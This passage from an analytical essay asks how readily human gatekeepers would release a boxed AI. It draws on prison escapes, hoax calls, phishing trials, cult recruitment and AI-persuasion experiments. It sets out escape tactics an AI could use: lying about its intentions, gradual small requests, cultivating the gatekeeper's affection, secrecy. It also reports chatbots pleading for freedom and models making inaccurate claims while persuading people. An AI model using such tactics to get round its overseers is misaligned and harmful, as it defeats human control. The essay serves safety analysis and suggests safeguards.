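The escape also required several safeguards to fail. The prison was supposed to search staff bags routinely, but WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) reported that it didn't, which is how Mitchell got the tools in. AP also reported negligent night counts, inadequate cell searches and poor supervision of civilian employees. Palmer passed on tools from Mitchell that were hidden in frozen meat, and WTSP reported that he received a six-month sentence.

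Nobody knows how many prisoners had tried to win over staff, or how many staff they had tried. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-Profile Escape* reports state officials' claim that no one had ever escaped from Clinton before, and describes widespread smuggling by guards and other employees. Staff there apparently broke rules for inmates fairly often but rarely helped anyone escape.

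The prison then installed cameras and gates, retrained staff and replaced its superintendent, according to a corrections department statement reported by BTPM (2016). In 2017, investigators found another improper relationship there between a civilian worker and an inmate.

### The hoax police calls

Between 1994 and 2004, someone posing as a police officer called American fast-food restaurants and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. The Kentucky Court of Appeals, in *McDonald's Corporation vs. Ogborn (Louise), et al* (2009), said he had succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone. Detectives blamed him for at least 70 searches over nine years, in as many as 30 states, according to the television station WHAS11. A Florida man was tried over one of the calls and acquitted, so the caller's identity remains unproven.

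According to the court's account of that call, on 9 April 2004 he told Donna Summers, an assistant manager in Mount Washington, Kentucky, that an employee had stolen a purse or wallet. Summers thought his description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was eighteen. On his instructions, Summers told Ogborn she could be searched in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station. Ogborn spoke to the caller and agreed to the office search. He had her undress gradually, and Summers took away her clothes and phone.

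The caller then wanted a man to watch Ogborn. A cook, Jason Bradley, spoke to him for several minutes, told Summers forcefully that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who stayed for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted Ogborn on the caller's instructions. The hoax ended only when Summers handed the phone to a maintenance worker, Tom Simms, and he and several other employees recognised the call as a fraud. The hoax had lasted more than three hours, about as long as a box game.

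*Man Gets 5 Years for Role in Fast-Food Strip Search Ploy* (ABC News, 2006) reported that Summers lost her job and entered a plea to a misdemeanour, and that Nix got five years in prison. Carl Shulman thought that a gatekeeper with a meaningful outside motive would hold out against Yudkowsky. Summers and Nix had strong outside motives to refuse, but they believed they were helping the police, and Summers may well have thought that refusing was the dangerous choice. High stakes therefore protect a person only if he can tell which choice is risky.

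The caller would ring dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him, according to *Update on Ogborn v. McDonald's* (2009) on the legal blog Overlawyered. The refusals went unrecorded. If he had made thirty calls for each success, for example, about 97% of them would have failed.

McDonald's told ABC News in *McDonald's Response* that it had warned managers before 2004, and that the manual in every American restaurant forbade such searches under any circumstances. The court, however, found that the company's lawyers had documented the hoaxes, and that the evidence supported a conclusion that management chose not to warn or train restaurant staff. It also accepted that a proper warning would have stopped the hoaxes. A rule in a manual may be little help to a manager who has never heard of the hoax and believes the caller is a police officer.

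### Ten fake emails

Researchers can measure refusals properly when an employer stages the deception. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. Phishing emails are disguised as legitimate messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. Each of 19,789 employees received about one simulated email a month and failed if they clicked the link.

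A phishing email about an Outlook password caught 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy caught 30.8%. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once.

These figures bear on whether repeated attempts on the same people are independent. If everybody were equally easy to fool and each email were a fresh trial, the eight most widely sent emails would have caught about 66% of employees at least once. If the same people had fallen for every email, the total would have stayed near 31%, the rate for the most effective one. In fact 56% were caught, even though not everyone received all eight. Avoiding one trick was therefore weak protection against a different one, as the forum user who imagined an AI with the combined skills of many persuaders had supposed.

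Training helped very little. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but Ho and colleagues note that they may already have been more careful.

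An earlier trial was even more discouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a failed test could make people more susceptible. By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reported that simulated emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% in six to eight months, although at least 35.5% of employees still fell for one. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of such training hotly debated. The hospital's results show that switching to a less tempting email can change the failure rate by far more than the training did, so a falling rate is hard to interpret without an untrained group.

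In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but were the victims in about a quarter of the successful attacks, which made them at least three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for one.

These emails needed only a moment's inattention from someone who thought the sender was genuine. The hospital also set its mail system to let the fake messages through, so the trial tested people without the filters that normally protect them. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than releasing an AI or joining a religious movement.

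### Workshops of the Unification Church

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954, and it became notorious in the West in the 1970s for recruiting young, well-educated people and marrying them in mass ceremonies. The sociologist Eileen Barker writes in *The Unification Church* (2018) that anxious parents concluded the church used nearly irresistible mind control, and that some paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

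Barker counted what happened to people who went to the church's workshops, which began with a two-day course. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her work, reported that of those who volunteered for the course, only 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. She also surveyed people at each stage. The archive British Religion in Numbers lists 1,621 workshop applicants, 217 attenders and 224 members in her data from 1978–79.

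The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found almost the same rate in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, a study of 21-day workshop sequences. 71% dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined.

The recruiters worked hard for these results. They never left guests alone and complimented them constantly. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she was given a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". This could work quickly on some people. The New York Review of Books described a recruit, Chris Edwards, who became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. When he phoned home, another member listened in.

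A story like his makes the method sound irresistible to anyone who doesn't know how many people resisted it. According to Barker, one reason the public overestimated the method is that people were more likely to count converts than those who left. Reports of AI-box games have a similar bias if refusals go unreported.

Workshop guests had agreed to listen, and probably few had resolved beforehand not to join, so in that respect they were easier targets than gatekeepers. But joining meant giving up a career and a home, while a gatekeeper in a game only has to type a few words.

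### What makes people yield

The expert witnesses in the Ogborn case agreed that the hoax worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. This fits Milgram's results. But Bradley refused the same supposed officer whom Summers obeyed, so the instinct is not equally strong in everyone or in every situation.

Gradual commitment probably also helped the caller. Summers began by calling an employee into an office, which any manager might do. Each later request was only slightly worse than the last, and refusing it would have meant admitting that she had already done something wrong. Mitchell's position was worse, because once she had smuggled in the first tool she could not report the plan without incriminating herself. The gatekeeper Tarwedge described a milder version when he said his mistake had been to discuss release at all.

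People also give in to people they like. Mitchell's romance with inmates and the compliments at the workshops are examples, and in both cases the liking developed over repeated contact. The caller got Summers to comply without such a bond.

The evidence is most consistent about isolation. Galanter found that people who joined the church had weaker personal ties outside it than those who dropped out late. The caller kept Summers on the phone, and his hoax ended when several employees considered it together. Lain and colleagues found that a company could detect new phishing campaigns quickly by having employees report suspicious emails, even though training didn't make individual employees harder to fool.

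Bradley's refusal shows that a second person is not enough as a safeguard without the power or duty to intervene. He was right about the call, but he only refused to take part, and the caller asked for somebody else.

### Why prison guards rarely free clever prisoners

The prison guard is a popular counterexample to the box game. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* notes that Yudkowsky, playing an AI, seems able to talk his way out about half the time, but calls it highly doubtful that he could persuade a real prison guard to free him within a few hours. Guards don't often let prisoners go voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are. On this view, the game must greatly exaggerate the danger.

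One reader replied that prison guards and AI gatekeepers face different incentives. A guard who frees a prisoner is almost certain to be caught, most prisoners have little to offer or threaten him with, and an escaped prisoner must spend the rest of his life in hiding. Another reader pointed out that someone who released a real AI might also face arrest and public fury, but that the game lets the AI player declare that no arrest will follow. The criticism is fair, because the game removes a deterrent that owners of a real box could keep. An AI might still have more to offer than a prisoner, such as a cure for a disease.

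The Clinton escape shows a different weakness in the objection, because Matt and Sweat got out without persuading a guard to open the gate. They obtained tools from people who would probably have refused to unlock a door, and relied on careless checks for the rest. Even if guards rarely free prisoners on request, staff may grant smaller favours much more often. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who hands over the equivalent of a hacksaw blade has not released the AI, but a real AI could ask for one.

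The low rate also owes much to the prison's locks, counts and searches, which the box game leaves out. But even with all of them in place, rare failures matter when one is enough. Suppose the officials were right that nobody had escaped from Clinton between its opening in 1845 and 2015. A clean record of 170 years is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance of escape as high as *p*, where

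(1 − *p*)¹⁷⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.7%.

At that rate, an escape within the next fifty years would be more likely than not. To keep the chance below 1% over fifty years, the yearly chance would have to be under about 1 in 5,000, and confirming that from a record without escapes alone would take roughly 15,000 prison-years.

New York was able to recover from the escape. The manhunt cost $23 million, according to the New York State Assembly's *O'Donnell Statement Regarding the Inspector General Report on Clinton Escape*, and police recaptured Sweat after about three weeks. Nobody knows whether the owners of an escaped AI could regain control of it, since it might have copied itself. So although the prison example is a good reason to lower one's estimate of how often a gatekeeper would yield, it isn't enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

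### What the gatekeeper knows

The table compares what the people in these cases knew with what a gatekeeper knows.

| Person | Knew who the persuader was | Thought the act was wrong or forbidden | Could consult others | Share who gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell at Clinton | Yes | Presumably | Only by exposing herself | Unknown |
| Summers on the phone | No | Apparently not | Yes, colleagues were nearby | Unknown; at least 70 searches |
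| Hospital employee | No | No | Yes | 1.8–30.8% per email; 56% in eight months |
| Workshop guest | Probably | No | Rarely, during the workshop | About 10% |
| Gatekeeper in a game | Yes | Yes, if he meant to refuse | No | 44% of documented games |
| Gatekeeper of a real AI | Yes | Yes | If the owners allow it | Unknown |

The hoax caller and the phishing emails succeeded because people were wrong about whom they were dealing with. A gatekeeper knows he is talking to an AI that may want to get out, so the AI can't pass itself off as the police or the payroll department. Most of the figures for hoaxes and phishing therefore don't apply to him. They are more relevant to a box with gaps in it, where an AI might send a message under another name to an employee who doesn't know it can send messages.

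Even if the gatekeeper knows he is talking to an AI, it could still lie about its intentions, how its owners treat it, or what will happen if it stays inside. Summers knew the office, the employee and the rules of ordinary decency, but one false claim was enough to make her misread the rest.

The persuaders in these cases could also choose their targets. The caller could hang up on a sceptical manager and ring another restaurant, and a phisher can write to an entire company. An AI with one gatekeeper has to persuade whoever the owners picked. The owners lose this advantage if they rotate dozens of people through the job, especially new recruits.

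The methods that don't need a false identity are more likely to carry over to an AI. It could start with a harmless request, be pleasant company every day, and encourage the gatekeeper to keep its secrets. Owners could counter this by limiting how long anyone serves as gatekeeper, requiring staff to report small requests, and letting a colleague end a conversation. Clinton had similar rules, but the staff didn't follow them.

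Mitchell's case is the most worrying precedent because she helped the men without being deceived about who they were. But it is a single case, chosen because she helped, and an unknown number of other employees have turned prisoners down. She had also seen the inmates in person, week after week, while a boxed AI would have only text. Some people have nevertheless become deeply attached to chatbots through text alone.

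## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

In 2002 no machine could converse well enough for anyone to test whether it could change a person's mind. Language models can, and researchers have now run randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people. Participants usually give their opinion on an issue, chat with an AI that argues for a particular position, and then give their opinion again. A control group chats about a neutral topic, because people's answers can change even without any persuasion. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

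Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a language model plays the boxed AI against human gatekeepers. In the closest study, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made choices such as whom to hire or which files to open to a coding assistant. An AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65% of the time, but only 30% when a second AI privately warned people about manipulation. Any estimate for a gatekeeper has to be inferred from experiments on opinions, quiz answers, petitions and donations.

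### Debate champions and professional canvassers

The best test of AI against skilled people is the set of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data, so others could notice if they later switched to a more flattering analysis.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. The AI shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

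| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In every group of human persuaders except the random workers, the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching improved their results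 by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

Averages could hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates, 9.9 points for a coached debater, did not exceed the AI's average. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, but the conclusion held when they removed that adjustment.

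The result most like a release in the AI-box experiment comes from people who initially opposed the position. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24–34% in the various human groups. But these people had only expressed an opinion on a policy, and a small shift is enough to turn an opponent who starts at 45 out of 100 into a supporter.

Most of the conversations are private, as in Yudkowsky's trials. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not share transcripts, because they often contain personal data and people could train more persuasive models on transcripts labelled with their results. But Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 examples and the measurements from the rest, so outsiders can check the statistics even if they can't read every argument.

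The paper lists several limits. The participants had chosen to take online surveys, and other people might respond differently. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than the people tested, and so might a friend the listener already trusts. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

### More facts, fewer of them true

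The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. This let the AI make about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The researchers can't tell whether each claim persuades people a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one of them is convincing, or whether people are just impressed by a long list.

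*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports earlier and larger experiments, with 76,977 people and 19 models, in which focusing on facts also worked better. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it just to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction.

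Models were less accurate when they were told to use more facts. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

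These results are hard to reconcile with what the box players say about their own wins. pinkgothic won with one character, one grievance and almost no facts. Tuxedage tailored a large share of his arguments to SoundLogic, yet in *Levers* personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points. Players may overrate tailoring, or it may matter more against someone determined to refuse. The models in *Levers* had at most some demographic details, the person's opinion and their stated reasons for it, whereas Tuxedage had researched his opponent.

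### When yielding costs money

A gatekeeper with money at stake loses it by giving in, but people in an opinion survey lose no money by changing their answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to the gatekeeper's situation. They paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

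When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so many of these errors would have happened anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the partner's effect. It was 70.2% for people working alone, 62.4% with a misleading human and 55.1% with a misleading Claude, a drop of about 8 percentage points with the human and 15 with Claude.

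That is a real loss, and people suffered it despite some warning. But unlike a gatekeeper, who already knows which answer he means to give, quiz takers had no commitment to defend and often didn't know the answer. It therefore made sense for them to listen to a partner who was sometimes right.

Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, whose performance stayed level, and lost roughly a point per question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. One likely reason is that people learned to distrust it. After participants had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. A similar experience with a human partner made no significant difference. A gatekeeper who catches the AI in an early lie might become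 distrustful in the same way, so two hours of conversation may not help the AI as much as expected.

Liu and colleagues thought that Claude succeeded partly because it used words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely". But the AI models that beat the debaters used fewer such words than the humans did, which weakens this explanation.

### Opinions and actions

For their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant talked to a canvasser or an AI, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of the 14.7 pence difference came from givers giving more, and the rest from more people giving. The researchers acknowledge that a pound is a small sum, and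 most participants presumably had no objection to helping children.

An earlier study by largely the same team, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed, by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

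The changes in opinion didn't predict the changes in behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be about 0.5, but a second experiment with eight strategies also found no clear relationship. The factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

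Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The experiments offer the least evidence that people can be persuaded to act against their own position, which is what a resolved gatekeeper would have to do. A gatekeeper who is secretly curious, or who half believes the AI deserves its freedom, is more like a supporter who has not yet signed. Carl Shulman, who was curious and indifferent to the money, may have been closer to this kind of gatekeeper.

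### Averages and moments

An average shift of 14 points could mean that everybody moves a little or that a few people move a lot. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 people by the path their opinions took. In one group of 44, opinions ended up about 4 points out of 100 closer to the AI's position. In the other group of 40, opinions shifted a lot early, then drifted partly back, and ended up about 44 points closer.

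Moore and colleagues sorted people with a method that always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so their result doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. They call their findings provisional and say that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved. Even so, the spread is a reason not to assume that the average describes a typical listener.

The drift back toward earlier opinions matters for an AI box because a gatekeeper who changes his mind only briefly can still release the AI. An experiment that measures opinions only at the end would miss someone who was convinced for five minutes in the middle. SoundLogic, who released the AI and later disowned the decision, might show almost no change in such an experiment if his opinion were measured a few weeks later.

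In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. This decay would help keep an AI in its box only if the box's owners made the gatekeeper confirm his decision some weeks later, without talking to the AI in the meantime.

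Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models make poor stand-ins for people. The models changed their opinions more for a persuader that just kept repeating that the proposition was true than for GPT-5. If a language model playing the gatekeeper opened the box, that would therefore be weak evidence that a person would.

### How the experiments differ from the game

| | Persuasion experiments | Box game |
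|---|---|---|
| Result | Average over hundreds or thousands of people | One person's yes or no |
| Starting point | An opinion, a guess at a quiz answer, or sympathy for a cause | A stated intention to refuse |
| What the listener knows | Sometimes that the partner may be unhelpful; in the debate experiments, not even whether it is an AI | That the other player wants to get out |
| Cost of giving in | Nothing, a quiz payment or part of £1 | From nothing to thousands of dollars, plus pride |
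| Time | Usually 7 to 14 minutes | Usually two hours or more |
| Persuader's knowledge of the listener | Little or none | Sometimes days of preparation |

The differences in time and preparation suggest that the experiments understate what an AI could do in a game, while the other differences mostly suggest that they overstate it. A well-informed gatekeeper might also be harder to persuade with a large number of facts. In the debate experiments, the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the policy, but still 5.4 points.

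Probably the most important difference is that surveys measure opinion, while the box game tests resolve. A commenter under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* planned to answer every offer by saying that it might very well be so, but that he wouldn't let the AI out either way. A researcher running a survey would count "that might very well be so" as a change of opinion and a success for the AI, even though the same answer concedes nothing in the box game.

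It also matters whether the listener knows what the persuader wants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But readers learn only the source from such a label, whereas a gatekeeper also knows from the start which decision the AI is working towards.

### Why the AI's lead does not give a release rate

Some arithmetic shows how little an average reveals about a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that each gatekeeper's willingness to open the box runs from 0 to 100, that all of them start at 0, and that they open it on reaching 50. Suppose too that an AI moves gatekeepers by an average of 14 points and a human debater by 8, which are close to the measured effects on opinions. If nobody moves backwards, the share of gatekeepers who reach 50 cannot exceed

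average shift / 50.

That is 28% for the AI and 16% for the debater, though both shares could also be zero. The AI might move everyone by exactly 14 points and never get out, while the debater moves 16% of people by 50 points and the rest not at all, and gets out 16% of the time. A higher average therefore doesn't show which of the two would be released more often.

The AI won over 48% of opponents, compared with 24–34% for human persuaders. This result is better evidence that it would do better than people, because it counts those who changed sides. The odds of changing sides were 0.92 with the AI and 0.32–0.52 with human persuaders, so the AI's odds were 1.8 to 2.9 times as high. If the same multiplier applied to releases, which nobody has tested, the AI's success rate would still depend mainly on how often a human player gets out.

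| If a human player would be released | The AI would be released |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 0.2–0.3% |
| 5% | 9–13% |
| 44%, as in the documented games | 58–70% |

The persuasion experiments provide no figures for the first column. The 44% comes from volunteers, and a trained gatekeeper with a career to lose might belong in the first row. The multiplier comes from the models of 2025 and early 2026, so it is also weak evidence about a superhuman AI, which might be far more persuasive or might be limited by how persuadable the listener is.

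An experiment could measure how often current models persuade gatekeepers to release them. Researchers would recruit gatekeepers with no connection to AI safety, give them money that they would lose if they released the AI, and have them talk to a model for two hours. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, a thousand games would cost £24,000 for the gatekeepers' time, plus the stakes. If 5% of the gatekeepers released the AI, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. If none did, the true rate for that model and that kind of gatekeeper would probably be below 0.3%.

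## People persuaded by chatbots outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet. But more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and some people have made sacrifices for a chatbot. An engineer lost his job after arguing that one was sentient, and other users campaigned to bring back a model its developer had withdrawn.

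These episodes can look like AI-box experiments that happened by accident. Four questions help to show how closely each one resembles a test of a gatekeeper:

- Had the person resolved to refuse?
- Did the person control something the AI was asking for?
- Was the system steering towards it?
- How many other people were exposed and not moved?

The last question is how many people were exposed to an attempt. One has to compare the number of successes with that total, as Barker did for the Unification Church's workshops.

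### The engineer and the enthusiast

Blake Lemoine belonged to a Google group that tested chatbots based on LaMDA, the company's language model, for hate speech and other toxic behaviour. The work convinced him that LaMDA was self-aware, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fortune (2022) quoted him as saying that if he hadn't known it was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or nine who happened to know physics. The chatbot's replies also changed his mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying humans.

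Lemoine submitted his case to Google, whose reviewers told him that the evidence didn't support it. He went public, and Google put him on paid leave, as Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) reported. Google confirmed on 22 July 2022 that it had fired him, according to NTD's *Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Bot Is 'Sentient'* (2022). Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (2022) reported that almost all other AI researchers thought he was wrong.

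Lemoine also said that LaMDA had asked him to find it an attorney and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). This part of the episode most resembles a box game, because the AI asked for something he could provide. But it asked for a lawyer, not for release, and he doesn't seem to have resolved beforehand to refuse such requests.

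Lemoine, like Summers in the police hoax, gave in even though he could lose his job. He presumably thought that ignoring a sentient being would be worse.

It's harder to say whether LaMDA was steering Lemoine. The system sent its highest-rated candidate reply each time. This may have made it more appealing to talk to, but it isn't evidence of a plan to obtain a lawyer. Lemoine also seems to have been the only member of his group who went public. Google's reviewers were not persuaded, although examining someone else's conversations is different from having them.

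In an account posted to a forum in 2023, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for years described falling in love with a chatbot within days. He had earlier read Lemoine's published conversations and thought Lemoine had lost his mind. Even after his own experience, Lemoine's transcripts did not move him, much as Yudkowsky had expected his own logs not to move readers. The engineer concluded that this kind of experience is highly individual.

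The engineer had created the character with one sentence describing her as an artificial general intelligence designed to be the perfect girlfriend. He expected flattery but got philosophy and sarcasm, which he admired, and he talked to her for hours without a break. Eventually the character asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, and returned to the subject when he avoided it. pinkgothic had won a box game in 2015 with much the same argument.

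He avoided the question by saying that he had no access to her source code or to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Afterwards he felt bad and began planning to build a model with a better memory and train it on their conversations so that she could continue. He wrote that he might have been unable to stop himself from letting out a true artificial general intelligence.

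He had long believed that such an AI was the greatest threat to humanity, so understanding the danger didn't protect him. But he had started the conversation for fun and had nothing to release. What he said he might have done is a guess about an imaginary case, though it is more credible than most such guesses because it is unflattering to him.

His own prompt probably explains much of the character's behaviour. Stories about captive machines are full of pleas for freedom, and a language model continues a text in a likely way. He came to a similar view after he restarted the conversation and the character boasted of manipulating people to bring about AI supremacy. He was no longer persuaded, and thought the model had drawn the boast from popular culture.

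One reader told the engineer that he had treated the chatbot like somebody he was courting, and had changed the subject whenever its answers stopped making sense. Another replied that this was no mistake if he wanted the experience, and the engineer agreed that he had given the chatbot a lot of leeway. He had also been depressed and had just left a relationship, but he warned readers not to take much comfort from that. Several readers described similar experiences, though nobody knows how many people had tried the same service and got bored.

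### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a study of online communities devoted to chatbot characters, reports that many members grieved as if a friend or lover had died. OpenAI restored the model within days in response to a campaign by users.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o even though it said GPT-5, the replacement, was less prone to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance and to sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

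Users couldn't restore GPT-4o themselves, but they could press OpenAI to do it. OpenAI is the closest thing to a gatekeeper in this episode, because it reversed its own decision to switch the model off. The campaign doesn't show that GPT-4o persuaded anybody to act for it, since customers often complain when they lose a product they like, and companies have commercial reasons to please them. Lopez first attributed the campaign's success to luck and later had doubts, but does not trace the campaign to anything GPT-4o wrote. It is also not known how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users took part.

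The campaign does matter for the common assumption that a boxed AI's owners can always turn it off. They may find this harder once many people have become fond of it.

### Delusions, lawsuits and published rates

Some people have suffered much greater harm. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health, and in February 2026 the company said a court had coordinated some of these cases into a single proceeding in California. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file more.

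The claims are allegations until a court has weighed them. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is reasonable, though a defendant would be expected to say it. The company had already acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations".

OpenAI's most recent published rates seem to be those in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table shows the share of weekly users whose conversations contained each sign. The head counts for October 2025 come from Platformer, which multiplied the rates by 800 million users. The last column applies the same rates to the 900 million users that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

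| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The rates don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because mental illness is common and some users would have been ill anyway. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it.

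OpenAI also warned that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 users in every 100,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 16 of them but also flags 54 other users. It then flags 70 in 100,000, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, but more than three-quarters of those flags are false alarms. The detector could also miss many real cases.

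A weekly rate also doesn't determine the yearly total. That total could range from 0.07% of regular users, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if they were different people each week.

The developer's choices affect how a chatbot responds to people in distress. In more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI's own automated tests rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's responses as acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. For conversations about emotional reliance, the figures were 97% and 50%. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the lower figures don't describe ordinary use. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

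The people in these conversations had not agreed to guard anything. Their crises and delusions are harms, and a reason for concern whether or not anybody ever builds an AI box, but they are not cases of someone releasing an AI. The figures are most relevant to AI boxes as a warning that a small share of a very large audience may become attached to a system, or lose touch with reality while talking to it.

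### Users who spread a persona's messages

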